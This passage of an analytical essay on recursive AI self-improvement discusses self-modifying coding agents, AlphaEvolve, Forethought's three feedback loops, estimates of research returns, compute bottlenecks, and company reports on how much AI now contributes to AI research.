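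All the rewriting takes place in the harness, and the underlying language model stays the same. The rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents are also fixed. The team excluded these rules from its definition of self-improvement and left making them editable for later. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems that make the improvement procedure editable, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents. In Hyperagents, one agent does the tasks and another proposes improvements, and both can change.

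The gains fed back only if a better coding agent is also better at rewriting coding agents. There is some reason to expect this, because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. But an agent could become excellent at fixing bugs in other people's software and no better at redesigning itself. A related system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, allows for this possibility by choosing which branches to pursue partly by how well an agent's descendants perform, which is close to measuring what Sunehag asks for. One could also measure how much of the progress came from feedback by having the original agent do all the rewriting, keeping everything else the same, and seeing how much slower the search becomes.

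By the procedure test, the Darwin Gödel Machine falls on both sides of the line. The parent helps to produce the next change, so changing the parent changes the procedure. The archive rules are also part of the procedure, but they never change. This boundary is unusually clear because it separates code that the agents can edit from code that they can't. The system's designers chose where to put it, and the Hyperagents team chose differently.

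A further limit, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that the system still relies on outside benchmarks to tell which changes are improvements. They cite experiments in which language models that revised their work without outside feedback stopped improving after a few rounds, and sometimes got worse. The benchmarks don't redesign the system, but without a reliable way to score its changes, it will soon accumulate bad ones.

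### An agent that improves its own supply chain

AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses language models, including the company's own Gemini, to propose changes to a piece of code, then runs the results and builds on the best ones. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, people have used it to improve data centre scheduling, circuit design, and kernels, the short programs that carry out basic operations on a chip, for matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a language model's computing time, so a faster kernel makes the next model cheaper to train.

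AlphaEvolve's gains can therefore return to it, but only indirectly. A faster kernel doesn't change AlphaEvolve's search. It saves time or money, which the company has to use to build a better Gemini, and that Gemini then has to be better at finding kernels. If a new kernel cut training time by 1%, a three-month training run would finish about a day early. The loop would sustain itself only if that day led to another improvement at least as large, which seems unlikely.

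By most tests that draw a boundary around the mind, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves an optimizer and AlphaEvolve improves tools. Yet the Darwin Gödel Machine left its model unchanged. AlphaEvolve can help to produce a better model, even though some of the software it improves, such as data-centre scheduling, is very unlike a mind. If the aim is to forecast, it makes more sense to trace what each improvement is used for next.

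### Three nested loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the whole AI industry and identifies three ways in which better AI could lead to better AI. AI could improve software, which covers training methods, data and everything else that isn't hardware. It could design better chips. And it could use robots to build more chips, which includes mining the materials and constructing the factories.

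Forethought expects AI to take over these jobs in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect data on their own work. Chip design is mostly virtual too, but much of the skill passes from one specialist to another at companies that don't build AI. Building chip factories requires capable robots. The table shows how the loops add up as AI takes over more of the work. "Effective compute" means computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

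| What AI has taken over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Software and chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | 10²³-fold |

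The percentages assume that AI has already taken over the work in question, and they exclude regulation, wars and anything else people might do to slow things down. Forethought says the numbers are very rough. The table is useful for showing what happens as the boundary moves outward. Acceleration becomes more likely because fewer inputs are outside the loop, but it starts more slowly because the delays get longer, such as the time it takes to build new factories.

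The system boundary is different in each row, and in none of them is it drawn around a mind. Chips are part of the surroundings in the first row, but the second includes their design in what improves.

### How much research returns

The percentages depend on estimates of *r*, the number of times research output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). Software counts as twice as good if it lets the same chips do twice as much useful research. If doubling all the work ever put into software makes it four times as good, *r* is 2.

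Now let AI do all the research. Twice as good software means twice as much research effort each month. But if *r* is below 1, it takes more than a doubling of the total effort to make the software twice as good again, and the extra researchers can't keep up. Each doubling of software takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. As with the loop gain, the threshold is 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go like this:

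| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 4 years | About 5,800 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 2 years | 256 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 8 days |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 2.2 months | 2 days |

These results follow from a formula that includes no delays or limits, so a real doubling in two days is not to be expected. Forethought's three months for training a new model would slow progress long before doublings became that fast, though a company can make smaller changes to an existing model more quickly.

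The values in the table come from actual estimates. For software, Davidson and colleagues start from research by the group Epoch AI on how much more efficiently programs now use computers. It gives an *r* of about 1.4 for programs that recognize photographs, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for another kind of problem-solver. These figures cover only efficiency, but new software also does things that older software couldn't do at all, which raises the estimate. A shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. After such adjustments, Davidson and Thomas Houlden arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

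That range includes both progress that slowly fades and progress that accelerates explosively, so the 50% chance reflects almost complete uncertainty. It is also hard to see why a chess program's *r* should resemble a language model's. Still, the estimates cluster near the threshold, which is higher than many sceptics would have predicted.

More surprisingly, Davidson and colleagues estimate that *r* was recently about 5 for chip research. They cut this to 3 because human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the research input, double it to 6 because a model trained on better chips is also more capable, and then lower it to about 4 because the easier discoveries are made first. Such a high *r* looks incompatible with the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites as evidence against an explosion.

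The two figures come from much the same history. If the industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 while its research productivity fell eighteenfold, its research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, which is about five doublings for each doubling of research effort.

Chip research did get much harder, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of output. Progress didn't accelerate, because a chip that was twice as good didn't provide twice as many chip engineers. The industry could recruit engineers only as fast as universities trained them. If an AI designed chips and ran on them, better chips would also provide more design labour. This largely answers the sceptics who cite the eighteenfold fall, though it doesn't show that the next twenty doublings are physically possible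 or that AI can do the engineers' work.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

An AI researcher with a new idea has to test it, which usually means training a model. If thinking comes to take almost no time or money while the number of chips stays the same, the chip supply may limit how fast research moves.

Suppose a typical project takes a week, with two days of planning and coding and five days of waiting for the experiment. An AI that plans and codes instantly makes the project only 1.4 times faster. Running many projects at once doesn't help if they all need the same chips. Computing power would then be a fixed factor, at least until someone built more chip factories.

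A milder version of this worry applies to the estimates of *r*. The numbers of researchers and computers have grown together, so some of the progress credited to researchers' thinking may have come from the added computing power. If the 1.4 for image recognition reflects both, and thinking contributed 60%, as in the calculation for hardware, then more thinking alone would give an *r* of 0.84, and progress would slow. Davidson and colleagues cite a review by Daniel Eth and Davidson that allows for this bottleneck and gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range for *r*.

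But better software also lets the existing chips do more. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed a video for investors in which Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains what the company calls compute multipliers. If training a model takes 100 units of computing power, a multiplier of 4 lets the company train the same model with 25 and use the other 75 for experiments. Brown says the multipliers stack, and he expects the company to discover them faster and faster once its model Claude can find them by itself.

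Stacking is a weaker property than feedback. Three twofold improvements multiply to a factor of 8, and a team that finds one a year will see exponential growth, even if none makes the next easier to find. Only Brown's expectation about Claude describes a feedback loop.

Brown's example also shows why the argument about chips is hard to settle. He notes that the company could still use all 100 units, to train a model that would previously have needed 400. If only very large experiments can show whether an idea works in the largest models, experiments will grow as fast as the savings and chips will stay scarce. If small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, every saving allows more research. Which of these is true probably depends on the kind of idea.

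OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an accidental test of whether chips are the bottleneck in AI research. In August new security rules restricted work on a model called Astra, and within a week the computing power given to Astra-class models for one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, which took up about 85% of what the restrictions had freed. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses waiting for the chips. This is what one would expect if chips were the bottleneck, although a company that has already paid for its chips would want to use them anyway. OpenAI also says that computing power may become more of a limit as others disappear. In Anthropic's description of full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder summarizes it, computing power is the only limit left.

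AI can also loosen the limit without building any factories. Each make of chip needs its own software, and Brown says it used to take dozens of engineers months to get Claude working on a new one. In 2026 Anthropic gave the job to its model Mythos, which had Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. This work didn't improve Mythos itself, but it gave Anthropic another supplier of chips, the resource it was shortest of.

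### What the companies measure

OpenAI's September report measures the effort that goes into its research. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays of AI labour for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the people worked. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, though OpenAI notes that it had more computing power too.

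According to the report, only a tiny share of the agents' output was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas were worth pursuing and decided when to train on a larger scale. OpenAI warns that the jobs hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the bottlenecks.

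In November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which looks at success on tasks as well as effort. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed, without any help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only about 25% of those that involved writing the complicated code that serves models to users. The averages therefore don't show how much success varies between kinds of work, and a research project that needs both kinds will progress only as fast as the one agents do worse.

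In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led an estimated 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimates relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution. In an earlier test, the company stopped real research sessions at difficult points and checked whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's score as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

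These shares don't show how much faster the work has become. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic put into use. Yet the company believed its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. That would not be possible if writing code had been most of the job.

In October 2026 Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of the code changes. An internal index of its models' capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One model did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organization. But the following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive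 self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was using the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

People outside the companies have less evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. More openness would help, but even the companies evidently can't determine the answer from their own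 data.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested AI agents on something more demanding than a task of a few hours. They asked the agents to find a new training technique that would match the gains from one in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. The paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the gains.

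This is a useful corrective to the figures about code, but it is a harsh test. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a single paper that had succeeded. Many human teams were presumably looking for better techniques at the same time, and most of them would also have scored badly against the successful one. A fairer comparison might be with a randomly chosen research team given the same problem and budget.

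### How the figures fit together

The companies drew their boundaries in different places, so their figures don't show which one is right. OpenAI's success rates measure how an agent performs on a task, and its workday figures measure a research department's use of labour. Anthropic's 26% concerns who directs the work. DeepMind's index treats the whole company, including its chips and managers, as one system and measures its output.

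A small calculation shows how DeepMind could report no speed-up while its chief called AI a major factor. Suppose AI doubles the speed of 40% of the work and does nothing for the rest. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 of the time it used to, so research is 1.25 times faster. Suppose also that the next advance needs 25% more work than the last one because the easier ideas are gone. It will arrive on the old schedule, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The trend will show no change, even though the advance would have taken 25% longer without AI.

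In the same example, AI could write nearly all the code if most of the work is something other than coding. Agents could also log three hours for every human hour, since much of their work may be on tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. The calculation doesn't prove that this happened at DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking a month later, about a faster release schedule, which a company can achieve by releasing smaller improvements more often.

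Measures of the results don't all agree either. According to The Next Web, the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from seven, whereas DeepMind's index has been steady. A feedback loop would produce this acceleration, but so would unusually heavy spending on chips, and the companies have been spending heavily.

None of these numbers is a loop gain. A high share of work led by AI shows that AI is inside the loop, and a research speed-up of 1.25 shows how much it contributes now, but neither shows whether a slightly better model would make the next one better by more or by less. To find out, a company could randomly assign some teams to use its previous model for a few months and compare their progress with that of teams using the newer one. It would then have to repeat this expensive experiment with each new generation to see whether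 the newer model's advantage was growing faster than the difficulty of the work.
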